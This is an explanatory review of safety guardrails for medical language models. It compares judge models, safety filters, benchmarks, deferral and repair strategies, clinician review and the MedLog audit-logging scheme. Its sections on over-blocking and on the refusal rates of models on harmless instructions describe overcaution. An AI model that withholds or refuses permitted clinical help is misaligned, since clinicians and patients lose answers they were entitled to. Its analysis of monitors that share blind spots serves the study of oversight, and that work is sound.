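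A more basic problem is that the system's own ratings determine its success. Nasarian and colleagues call an answer "deployable" if both ratings are 2 or lower, which is also the condition for releasing it, so every released answer counts as a success. On all three test sets, the complete system's deployable rate and block rate add up to 100%, so the deployable rate provides no additional information. No clinician assessed the released answers.

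One test of the hallucination judge used independent labels. The judge rated true and false answers to the same questions, and its AUROC was 77%. This is well above chance, but the judge still often failed to rate a false answer as riskier than a true one. It was weakest on false claims that sounded plausible, which patients are least likely to question. Some of the 99.5% may contain such claims.

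### General safety filters on medical questions

CareGuardAI's judges apply medical criteria. A hospital could instead install a general safety filter that a technology company has trained to detect harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested four such filters on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 benign ones. The high-risk queries cover ten topics, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and lethal drug interactions. About 40% have a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. The benign queries come from US medical exam questions.

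| Filter | High-risk queries blocked | Benign queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B (IBM) | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 46.0% | 0.2% |

These percentages come from the preprint's main table, and they conflict with the counts in the same table. For Granite Guardian, the table lists 97.5% but also 1,063 of 1,100, which is 96.6%. For ShieldGemma, it lists 98.5% but also 1,044 of 1,100, which is 94.9%. The percentages are probably right, because changing one digit in each count (to 1,073 and 1,084) would make the counts match the percentages.

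Another result supports the higher figure for ShieldGemma. Li and colleagues also scored whole systems for safe helpfulness and gave blocked queries zero, so a system's score roughly indicates how many queries got past the filter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2 out of 100 on its own and 1.3 with ShieldGemma in front of it. The score would have been about 5 if the filter had missed 56 queries, as the count implies.

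The false-positive rates are less certain because the appendix lists lower figures than the main table: 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's filter. The main table is the better source because it covers all four filters and its percentages match its counts of benign queries. The choice matters most for ShieldGemma, whose rate is four times as high in the main table as in the appendix.

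How much a filter helps depends on the model it is applied to. Without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of the high-risk queries, and Llama Guard reduced this to 0.1%. The same filter reduced the rate for OpenBioLLM, a medical model, from 61.8% to 0.1%. Both systems lost almost all of their safe helpfulness, because the filter replaces the model's answer with a standard refusal. For Llama 3.1, this loss outweighed the gain in safety, because the unfiltered model had usually withheld the dangerous details and offered safer guidance.

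The larger limitation for a clinical guardrail is that the test applied these filters to requests, and most of the high-risk requests concern deliberate harm. The doctor's question about enoxaparin is harmless and should pass all four filters. The danger arises if the model then recommends the wrong dose, and the test did not measure whether the filters can detect that.

### Whether the check uses the patient's details

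*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on prescriptions for individual patients. Each of its 5,001 cases combines a prescription with a 20-field patient profile that includes kidney function, allergies and current medicines. The guardrail must classify the prescription as safe or unsafe and identify which of 17 kinds of risk apply. A language model wrote the cases from drug reference works, and medical students reviewed about 10% of them. About half of the safe cases look risky, so a guardrail that flags every abnormal result will score poorly.

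The researchers tested the guardrails before and after training them on patient profiles. The 729 test cases involve 11 drugs that did not appear in the training data. These are four of the safety filters they tested:

| Filter | Unsafe stopped, before training | Safe stopped, before training | Unsafe stopped, after training | Safe stopped, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 97.4% | 80.3% | 95.8% | 8.9% |
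| ShieldGemma 9B | 93.4% | 60.9% | 96.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 70.7% | 13.7% | 96.3% | 12.3% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 14.3% |

Before further training, Llama Guard 2 blocked nearly all the unsafe prescriptions but also four out of five safe ones, and the older Llama Guard 7B blocked almost nothing. Developers built both filters to detect harmful content in conversations, so their poor results on prescriptions are not surprising.

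Khosravi and colleagues also found that adding or removing the patient's profile barely changed the verdicts of untrained models, including a medical one. A guardrail built on such a model will tend to give the same verdict on 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day whether the patient's creatinine clearance is 20 or 100. It may still have high sensitivity if it flags enoxaparin in general.

The training used explanations that linked each risk to a field in the profile. For the results in the table, the model also had to write out its evidence on each kind of risk before giving a verdict. Models given equivalent training without patient information were 12 to 20 percentage points less accurate. They stopped a similar share of unsafe prescriptions, but only by stopping many more safe ones. A trained model's performance also fell when the researchers removed the profile from its input or swapped in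 another patient's, which is good evidence that the trained models were using the profile.

Training can change the balance between a guardrail's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, just as moving a threshold can. One training method rewarded correct verdicts and penalized missed unsafe cases most heavily. It raised the sensitivity of ShieldGemma 2B from 95.3% to 98.4%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 15.4% to 40.1%. A hospital that updates to a newly trained version of its guardrail may therefore see many more interventions even if it changes no settings.

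The most accurate model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, stopped 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and 7.2% of safe ones. Across the 729 cases, it missed about 15 unsafe prescriptions and wrongly stopped about 25 safe ones. The trained models did worse on data from real patients. They found most of the hazards that a set of fixed rules had identified, but only 27% to 41% of the risk categories they flagged matched those rules. The rules were imperfect, so some of the flags that didn't match may have been correct. Khosravi and colleagues describe their models as research prototypes.

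### Where judges and physicians disagree

A patient's record does not contain everything a check might need, such as how a particular clinic handles refill requests. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to supply some of this local knowledge. They used messages from Stanford Health Care, where a language model drafts replies to patients for clinicians to edit. One automated checker received the patient's message, the draft and information from the record. A second checker also received up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies.

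A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57. The basic checker flagged errors in 43 and the enhanced one in 36. The enhanced checker must have missed at least 21 of the 57, and more if any of its 36 were false alarms.

The researchers chose the sample so that half of the drafts had at least one automated flag, so the 57% is not the error rate of ordinary drafts. In the full set of 1,570, the two checkers flagged only 350 and 307. The list of possible errors also includes lack of empathy and excessive brevity, which are rarely dangerous.

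The enhanced checker flagged fewer drafts than the basic checker but performed better. It identified 58% of the specific errors that the physician had labelled, and 44% of its own error labels matched the physician's. The basic checker's figures were 29% and 23%.

The checkers also tended to find different problems from the physician. One checker flagged poor communication in 37 drafts and the other in 32, while the physician flagged it in 16. The physician found faults in clinical reasoning more often than the checkers did. Both checkers had particular trouble with breaches of the clinic's own workflow, many of which depend on unwritten procedures. The enhanced checker sometimes missed these breaches even when the past replies contained examples.

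Another study found that the judge flagged far more responses than physicians did. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models answer clinical questions, many of them with relevant information removed. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4-nano, labelled responses unsafe if they gave a definite diagnosis or plan on insufficient evidence without making the uncertainty clear or asking for the missing information. Afrasyab is a physician and founded the company that paid for the work.

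Three physicians rated 120 of the responses without knowing the judge's labels. The judge flagged 44% of them (about 53) as unsafe, while the physician majority rated 6.7% (8) unsafe. The judge's flags included all eight, but the other 45 or so were false alarms. If a hospital had used this judge to block answers, it would have withheld more than five acceptable answers for each unsafe one.

Eight unsafe responses are too few to establish that the judge rarely misses one. Afrasyab therefore assembled another 72 responses, chosen to include more unsafe answers. The judge flagged all six that a majority of the physicians considered unsafe, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. It also flagged 45% of the responses that a majority considered safe.

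Replacing the judge had much the same effect as moving a threshold. Afrasyab gave the same criteria to a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and had it rate 3,534 responses. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 of these unsafe that Sonnet labelled safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. Two physicians reviewed a sample of these disagreements and sided with Sonnet in all 46 that they could judge. Sonnet raised fewer false alarms, but it is unknown how many unsafe responses it missed, because the physicians found only one unsafe response among those it rated in the 72-response set.

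Physicians' ratings need checking too. A third physician reviewed the disputed responses and labelled 88% of them unsafe, usually giving almost identical reasons. Afrasyab excluded those ratings as unreliable.

Chen and colleagues' checkers flagged fewer texts than the physician did, while Afrasyab's main judge flagged more than six times as many. The two studies used different models, texts and definitions of an error, so neither can be used to estimate a physician's count from another judge's count. A hospital has to compare its own judge with clinicians on its own cases, and repeat the comparison if it changes the judge.

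### Layered checks and shared blind spots

Developers often respond to these errors by adding a second check, as in the two-stage suicide-risk classifier of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. If a system releases a recommendation only when both checks pass it, an unsafe one reaches the user only when both checks miss it.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unsafe recommendations. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and 10 out of 1,000 unsafe recommendations would get through.

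Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe recommendations are undetectable for both checks, perhaps because the record lacks the patient's kidney results. Each check still misses 100 out of 1,000:

- Both checks miss the 50 undetectable recommendations.
- Each check also misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3% of them.
- If these remaining misses are independent, both checks miss 5.3% of 5.3% of the 950, which is between two and three recommendations.

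Together the checks miss about 53 recommendations, or 5.3%, which is five times as many as simple multiplication suggests, even though neither check performs worse on its own. A third check with the same blind spot would barely help, since the 50 undetectable recommendations would still get through.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 10% of safe recommendations, two independent checks together will stop 19%. A second check that misses many of the same unsafe recommendations as the first can therefore take up nearly as much extra clinician time as an independent one while preventing far less harm.

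The basic and enhanced checkers in the Stanford clinic workflows shared a blind spot. Both had trouble with rules that nobody had written down, although the enhanced checker had more information. The two judges in CareGuardAI probably share other blind spots, because they are the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different instructions. If that model has learned a false claim about a drug, the clinical-risk judge may rate the advice as safe and the hallucination judge may label it as true. LingSante MedGuard is also a single model. Its developers trained it with the help of six specialist models, for tasks such as calculation and checking evidence, but its six skills are not six independent checks because one model performs them all.

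The same concern arises when a judge shares a base model with the system it checks. If the model that recommended the enoxaparin dose learned the wrong kidney-function threshold, a judge built on the same base model probably learned it too and will approve the dose.

Such a judge could still catch occasional lapses. In Liu and colleagues' emergency cases, a model that gave a dangerous response to a case seldom did so in all three rounds, so a second check by the same model might have caught some of these errors. It would have been much less likely to catch the few that recurred every time.

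There is little direct evidence on how much a shared base model matters in medicine. Afrasyab's main judge came from the same company as one of the four models it rated, but the study was not designed to isolate the effect of this. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may share some errors.

Checks that use different evidence are more likely to fail on different cases. For example, a dose rule that reads creatinine clearance from the laboratory record fails when the result is missing or out of date, while a judge that reads the model's explanation fails when a wrong explanation is convincing. Both can still miss the same unsafe recommendation. A hospital can't work out how often this happens by multiplying their separate miss rates, so it has to run both checks on the same set of known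 unsafe recommendations and count those that neither stops.

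## What happens after a recommendation is withheld

If one of these checks works and the guardrail blocks the recommendation of 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day, the doctor still needs a dose to treat the patient's blood clot. Whether blocking the recommendation helps the patient depends on what the doctor receives instead and how soon.

### Deferral messages

A deferral message has fixed text, so it arrives at once and can't give a wrong dose, but it also can't give the right one. Wu and colleagues give the example "Please consult your healthcare provider", which might suit a patient but doesn't help the doctor who asked about enoxaparin.

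An emergency physician reviewed 20 cases in which the Duke guardrail had substituted such a message. The physician, who did not know the guardrail's verdicts, rated none of the messages as potentially harmful but flagged all 20 for missing critical information. The review could not show what patients would have done after reading the messages.

Emergencies are the most worrying case. Without a guardrail, Qwen 2.5 7B broke a rule in 92% of the synthetic emergency cases in the Duke test. Blocking such an answer spares a patient with stroke symptoms from false reassurance, but the replacement text doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance. A hospital could write a second, urgent message for emergencies, but the guardrail would then need to recognise them, and it would miss some.

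In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (2026), Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how much deferral messages achieve in a fairly simple task. Language models played both a patient preparing for a colonoscopy and a coach who had the hospital's written instructions. Human raters checked 50 dialogues from each of four models. They counted an error as harmful if following the advice could spoil the bowel preparation, break a medication or fasting rule, or get the procedure cancelled.

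The researchers then ran the answers through a judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1. They replaced every answer that it classified as incorrect with advice to contact the provider, and counted the errors again:

| Model | Answers | Answers with errors, before and after | Answers with harmful errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 80 → 27 | 33 → 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 52 → 29 | 30 → 18 |
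| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 23 → 15 | 9 → 8 |
| o3 | 231 | 15 → 12 | 10 → 9 |

The filter removed two thirds of Mistral's harmful answers but only one harmful answer each from GPT-4.1 and o3, which a hospital would be more likely to choose. Many of the harmful errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that the patient needs a driver.

Even these gains are flattering, because the count treated every deferral as correct. The judge's published accuracy, precision and recall on 252 expert-rated answers imply that it rejected about 41. Roughly 23 of those were wrong and 18 were acceptable, and it passed another 17 wrong answers. (Some of the 18 did contain small slips that the experts had let pass. One answer, for example, put Tylenol in the wrong class of painkillers.)

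Deferral is sometimes right, since the raters found that the instructions did not contain the answers to between 9 and 13 of the 30 questions they sampled from each model. But Kaumenova and colleagues conclude that the filter would probably be counterproductive with real patients, because it would also send people to the clinic with questions that their instruction sheet covers.

### Repairs, with and without a clinician behind them

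A repair gives the user an answer, but it adds the delay of one or more extra calls to the model. The user normally sees only the final version. A repair can fail undetected if the new answer passes the check but still contains the original fault, as in the enoxaparin example, where the model looked up the kidney result and kept the dose. It can also fail because the model uses up its attempts without producing an answer that passes, and the system then has to handle the case another way.

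The Duke experiment compared two ways of handling blocked or escalated answers. With "handoff on", the user received a deferral message in place of each one, on the assumption that a clinician would take over. With "handoff off", the researchers scored the original answer as if it had reached the user. No clinician handled cases in either version. Wu and colleagues describe the second version as an engineering test, not a plan for running a system without clinicians.

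They also compared a guardrail that blocks every violation immediately with one that first attempts up to two repairs. These are the results on the 200 synthetic cases. A released violation is an answer that broke a rule and reached the user, as a share of all 200, and both columns for it refer to the version with repairs:

| Model | Blocked, no repairs | Blocked, with repairs | Escalated, with repairs | Released violations, handoff on | Released violations, handoff off |
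|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.0% | 30.0% | 48.5% | 3.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 22.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

With the handoff on, all five models look about equally safe. Under the block-only guardrail, released violations were 3.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Sonnet. Qwen's rate was that low because the guardrail blocked 81% of its answers, so a doctor using that system would have received an answer to about one question in five. Repairs raised the share of answers that reached the user from 89.5% to 99.5% for Sonnet and from 19.0% to 21.5% for Qwen.

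Most of this difference comes from how often a repair works. Repairs succeeded in about 95% of Sonnet's 22 attempts and about 5% of Qwen's 103, largely because Qwen often produced a malformed safety card. When the researchers added more explicit prompts for rebuilding the card, the share of Qwen's answers released rose to 51.5% and escalations fell to 18.5%. They recommend these prompts as the default, although the same prompts raised Meditron's escalations from 11.5% to 19.0%.

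Wu and colleagues state that the models rank in the same order by repair success as by violations with the handoff off, but Llama is an exception. Its repairs worked as often as Sonnet's, yet its violation rate with the handoff off was 34.5%. Nearly all of Llama's stopped answers were blocked for a mismatched patient identifier, and those blocks never go to repair. A hospital therefore needs to know both how often repairs succeed and how many stopped answers are never sent for repair.

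The figures with the handoff off are also less reliable than they appear. A guardrail that only blocks doesn't change the model's answers, so the violation rate with the handoff off should match the rate for the model alone. The two rates were 82.0% and 65.0% for Qwen, and 45.5% and 62.5% for Llama. The preprint's main text doesn't explain these gaps. The runs may have differed in their prompts or in the answers the models happened to give, so smaller differences between settings are weak evidence of a real effect.

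A more serious limit is that, as with CareGuardAI, the researchers scored released answers by the guardrail's own rules. They also counted deferral messages as safe. In a larger test with Llama 3.1 70B, on 2,935 scenarios built from three hospitals' records, the guardrail with repairs released 98.0% of the answers, and the rate of released violations was 0.0%. The five potentially harmful answers that a physician found among 30 released ones came from this test, and the physician rated two of them catastrophic.

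### Review by a clinician

A clinician who receives an escalated draft needs the original question, the relevant part of the record and the reason the draft was withheld. The user usually sees a holding message while waiting, and the length of the wait depends almost entirely on staffing.

The fastest arrangement is a clinician who watches live. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, before an urgent care appointment in Boston. A physician followed every chat over a shared screen and had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

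- an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chatbot
- potential clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Nobody had to interrupt a chat. The physician also spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors, so a chat could contain mistakes and still not be counted as stopped. Having a physician supervise each chat was a sensible precaution for a first test with real patients, but it occupied a physician for the whole of every conversation.

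Other services allow a short delay. With Mo, a chatbot run by the French company Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

Without a firm deadline, an escalation can wait much longer. *A Pilot Study of Integrated Digital Tools at a School-Based Health Center* describes a health questionnaire that emailed its alerts to staff, outside the clinic's main record system. The nurse practitioners usually read them at the end of the day, after the patients had left. If a guardrail escalated an enoxaparin dose to the same inbox, it would keep an unsafe dose from reaching the patient but delay treatment by hours.

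The number of escalations matters as much as the deadline. Primary care physicians already spend about an hour and a half a day on some 150 inbox messages, or just over half a minute each, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. Proper review takes longer. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that draft clinical notes, reports that editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average in simulation. If reviewing an escalated recommendation took as long, a clinic with 200 recommendations a day would need more than seven hours of review at Qwen's escalation rate and less than five minutes at Sonnet's. A reviewer with seven extra hours of work will presumably read faster and miss more, especially omissions, which *For the record* describes as hard for human reviewers to spot too.

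### Withholding all advice until a physician approves it

A hospital can avoid the problem of choosing which recommendations to escalate by escalating all of them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of AMIE that interviews patients but must not give any of them an individual diagnosis or recommendation. It works in four steps:

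1. One part of the system, the dialogue agent, asks about the patient's symptoms and history.
2. Before each message goes out, a second part, the guardrail agent, checks it for individual medical advice. If it finds any, it rewrites the message, up to three times.
3. After the interview, a third part writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note and the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

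The physician can do this at any convenient time, and no one has to watch the interview. The dialogue agent also has instructions not to give advice, but the researchers did not think this was enough, because patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

People disagree about what counts as individual advice, which the guardrail agent has to detect. Three medical students labelled whether each of 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations contained such advice, and their agreement was 80%. The agent's accuracy was 96%, but the researchers measured this against the labels of the two students who agreed most, on conversations that the researchers had also used to tune the agent's instructions.

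The researchers then tested the whole system in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same restriction on giving individual advice. The chatbot avoided such advice in 90.0% of consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7%, and the physicians in 71.7%. An evaluator found definitely individual advice in none of the chatbot's consultations, 5% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 15% of the physicians'.

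Possible advice got past the guardrail in about six of the chatbot's 60 consultations, though all of it was borderline. In one, the chatbot told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help, "but for now, that's fine". That could reassure someone whose reading was abnormal. Some breaches by physicians were clear. In one, a physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were on the way to adjust her medication, although the supervising physician had not yet approved the plan.

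These figures don't show that the chatbot is more disciplined than physicians in general, because medical training teaches doctors to link questions about symptoms to a diagnosis, and nobody had trained these participants to suppress that habit. Only one evaluator rated each consultation. All the researchers work for Google's parent company, which funded the study.

The physicians' review was less encouraging. The supervising physicians approved the chatbot's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They spent about 40% less time on each review than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. But their edits improved the quality of the chatbot's diagnosis in only 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Independent physicians judged that the supervisor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. The supervisors consistently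 caught invented details, but they found editing mentally demanding, partly because the chatbot's notes were long.

This is a problem for any guardrail that relies on escalation, because the safety of an escalated recommendation depends on the quality of the review. The supervisors had no training in the task and may have differed from the evaluators on what a good note contains, so practice might improve the results. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that a clinician's edits improve a recommendation.

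Withholding all individual advice is also a problem in urgent cases. The system's definition of individual advice includes referrals and any other intervention suited to the patient, so read literally it would cover "call an ambulance". Supervisors could only send the message or request a follow-up, and in interviews some asked for a way to call the patient directly or arrange emergency care. A system like this needs an exception for emergencies, so that urgent advice doesn't wait for the physician.

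### Hard stops on orders

If the doctor has already turned the recommendation into an order, the guardrail can block the order. This is called a hard stop, and it works like the hard limits on infusion pumps. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some hard stops can be lifted, for example by calling a pharmacist or a specialist. The order is then delayed until the doctor reaches someone who can lift the stop.

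Requiring a phone call strongly deters overrides. One hospital system required physicians to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests, and they called for only 3% of the alerts. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes this example and reports that the stop avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the physicians' time on the phone. The low call rate may mean that nearly all the repeat tests were unnecessary, or that some physicians gave up on tests they wanted.

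Giving up on a repeat blood test is seldom dangerous, but delaying a drug can be. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a near-hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment. Softer alerts are easier to ignore, and the same review cites a finding that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

For the enoxaparin order, blocking the second daily dose protects the patient, but blocking the whole order leaves the clot untreated. A better guardrail would withhold the twice-daily schedule, offer the once-daily one for the doctor to confirm, and page a pharmacist if the doctor disagrees.

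### When the guardrail withholds too much

Measures that count only what reaches the user can make a guardrail look better the more it withholds, because they don't show how much was withheld. When Wu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations written by physicians, the rate of released violations was 0.0%, but the guardrail let through only 9.8% of the answers. After the researchers trained the model further, the guardrail let through 64.3% of the answers, and the rate of released violations was still 0.0%.

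Withholding more recommendations does not reliably make a system safer. Some evidence for this comes from models' own refusals, which differ from guardrail blocks but have the same effect on the user. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and on matching harmless ones. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and how often a model did this had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones. A high refusal rate may therefore make a model less useful without making it safer.

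Withholding recommendations can also harm some patients more than others. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. These rates are low, and newer models in the same test refused almost no questions. But a guardrail built on a language model could have a similar bias, which a hospital would not notice from an overall block rate.

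It is much harder to find out what people do after a refusal. A patient who receives a deferral message might call the clinic, give up, or ask a public chatbot that has no clinical guardrail. The Duke and colonoscopy experiments had no real patients, so they can't show how common each response is. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, points out that safety benchmarks usually consist of single exchanges and so end at the refusal. Its definition of a refusal includes any reply that redirects the person to another topic without meeting the request, so most deferral messages would count. A hospital could learn more by asking a sample of patients who received deferral messages whether they got an answer, from whom, and how long it took.

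## What to record for each check

A hospital can follow up patients who received deferral messages only if its log identifies them. The log also has to serve people who weren't there when the guardrail acted, such as a pharmacist who investigates a bleed six weeks later. If the patient was the one in the enoxaparin example, the pharmacist would want to know:

- what the model recommended, and whether the guardrail withheld it
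- which rule or score led to the verdict, and which versions of the model and guardrail were running
- what the doctor saw instead, and after how long
- what the doctor ordered
- what happened to the patient

The data for each check come from different systems at different times. The guardrail returns its verdict within seconds and the pharmacy system receives the order some minutes later, but evidence of a bleed may not reach the patient's record for days.

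### Why a log of blocks is not enough

The simplest log has one entry for each block. It omits the total number of recommendations checked, so readers can't calculate the share that were blocked. Suppose the log lists 40 blocks in March and 80 in April. If the guardrail checked 1,000 recommendations in March and 4,000 in April, the share it blocked fell from 4% to 2% even though the number of blocks doubled.

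A log of only blocked recommendations also leaves out the unsafe ones the guardrail missed. If the double dose of enoxaparin gets through, the log has no entry for it, so the pharmacist can't tell whether the guardrail checked the dose against the right kidney result, checked it without one, or never ran. The first case requires a better rule, the second better data and the third a software fix. The hospital also can't sample released recommendations for clinicians to review if it hasn't recorded them.

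The log therefore needs an entry for every check, including the great majority that end in release.

### MedLog's nine fields

Servers and network devices have long reported events to a central log in a common format called syslog. Medical AI has no equivalent, according to Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, who propose one called MedLog. It creates a record each time a model runs, with nine fields:

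1. The header has the time, the server, the version of MedLog and the identifiers that link this record to others.
2. The model field identifies the model and its version.
3. The user field names whatever called the model. This may be a clinician, a scheduled job or another AI system, and if possible the field also traces the call back to the person who started it.
4. The target is the patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output.
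5. The inputs are the prompt and data that the model received, or references to them if they are too large to copy.
6. The internal artifacts are intermediate products such as reasoning traces, retrieved documents and confidence scores. This field is optional.
7. The outputs are what the system presents to a patient or clinician.
8. The outcomes are later clinical actions and results.
9. The feedback field holds users' ratings and comments.

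Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, which describes an early version of the software interface, defines five kinds of message for building a record. The first, sent to the log when the model starts, fills in the record's first five fields. The other four add artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as they arrive. Because the first message arrives before the model answers, a record exists even if the model crashes.

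Every message has its own event identifier. It can also include a parent identifier, which identifies the event it expands on, and a run identifier, which all events in the same run share. If a guardrail sends a draft back for repair, the run identifier can connect both drafts to the doctor's original question.

Noori and colleagues estimate that full records for one hospital take up gigabytes to terabytes a day. MedLog therefore lets a hospital keep compact records of all model use and add detailed traces only under rules it has set in advance. The hospital might record everything during a pilot or after a major update, then switch to a random sample or to cases that look risky. It can also delete the detailed traces sooner than the summaries.

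Keeping detailed traces only for risky cases saves space but biases the log. As Noori and colleagues acknowledge, this favours cases that someone already recognises as unusual and may leave out the routine ones in which a slow failure would first appear. For a guardrail, the bias would be severe if "risky" meant "stopped by the guardrail", because the detailed traces would cover only the errors it had caught. The log should therefore also include a random sample of released recommendations, recorded in the same detail.

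### What a guardrail adds

MedLog has no specific field for a recommendation that a guardrail blocks. Its outputs field is only for content that reaches a person. The blocked draft would fit best in the internal artifacts field, but that field is optional, so a hospital could follow MedLog and still keep no record of what its guardrail withheld.

MedLog creates a record when a model runs, so a language-model judge would get its own record. A fixed rule might not, because it is ordinary code. The hospital would then have to attach the rule's result to the record of the model that wrote the draft.

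A guardrail log therefore needs some further entries, which fit within MedLog's fields if the hospital makes them compulsory:

- **The original draft**, word for word. A reviewer who has only the final message can't judge whether the guardrail was right to stop the draft.
- **The rule or score, and the threshold.** The log should hold scores for released recommendations too. With them, a hospital can work out how many more recommendations a stricter threshold would have stopped.
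- **The values that the check used**, with the time of each measurement. A pointer to the patient's chart may later lead to a newer or corrected result.
- **The guardrail's version**, including its rules, prompts and any judge model. Without a version number, a jump in flags like the one that followed the Shanghai hospital's revised mometasone rule could pass for a change in prescribing.
- **The verdict**, and whether the guardrail acted on it or was only recording it in shadow mode. "Did not run" has to be a separate value, because a check that timed out and a check that found nothing wrong both let the draft through.
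- **Each repair attempt**, with the instruction and the new draft.
- **The replacement text** that the user saw, and when it appeared.
- **Any override**, with the person's role and reason.

Here is how the log might look for the enoxaparin request if the guardrail had a rule on the daily dose and allowed one repair. The model runs twice, so MedLog would create two linked records. All the details are invented.

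| MedLog field | First draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event A, run 5512, 09:02:11 | Event B, parent A, run 5512, 09:02:16 |
| Model | Dosing model 4.2 | Dosing model 4.2 |
| User | Doctor 88 | Guardrail 2.3, on behalf of doctor 88 |
| Target | Patient 417 | Patient 417 |
| Inputs | Dose question; weight 80 kg; creatinine clearance 20 mL/min, measured at 04:10 | The same, plus the instruction "Adjust the schedule for kidney function" |
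| Artifacts: draft | 80 mg twice a day | 80 mg twice a day |
| Artifacts: check | Guardrail 2.3, active; rule R7; daily dose 160 mg, limit 80 mg | Guardrail 2.3, active; rule R7; daily dose 160 mg, limit 80 mg |
| Artifacts: verdict | Repair | Escalate; no repairs left |
| Outputs | None | 09:02:21, "A pharmacist is reviewing this dose"; 09:14:05, "80 mg once a day" |
| Feedback | None | Pharmacist 12 agreed with the verdict; no override; reason: clearance below 30 |
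| Outcomes | None | Order for 80 mg once a day at 09:17; automated search found no recorded bleed within 7 days |

The pharmacist who reads this record later can see that the model made the same mistake twice, even with the kidney result in its input and an instruction to use it. A log of final outputs would contain only the holding message and the correct dose. The times also show that the intervention caused a wait of about 12 minutes.

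The log should record an override as a new entry and leave the original verdict unchanged. If the pharmacist had released the double dose, that alone would not have made the verdict a false alarm, because the person who overrides a check can be wrong. In a Vietnamese trial of MedLog, a study clinician assessed alerts about patients with tetanus. For one patient, the clinician dismissed or marked as uncertain five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade.

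The outcome is the weakest entry in the table. A patient who bled may have gone to another hospital, where the search would not find the bleed, and the lack of a bleed doesn't prove that the intervention prevented one. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong each link is, so that a clinician's statement that the advice led to the order counts for more than an order that merely came soon after it.

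### What MedLog found in practice

Noori and colleagues report on four trials of MedLog:

| Place | What the model did | Patients | Records | One record for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | Five-minute prediction |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus | 15 | 3,406 | Alert, when the predicted probability passed 50% |
| San Diego | Answered questions for reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | Call to the language model |
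| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Prediction |

None of them tested a guardrail on a language model's clinical advice, and only the San Diego system used a language model. The Bern trial comes closest because it led the hospital to withhold some of a model's output.

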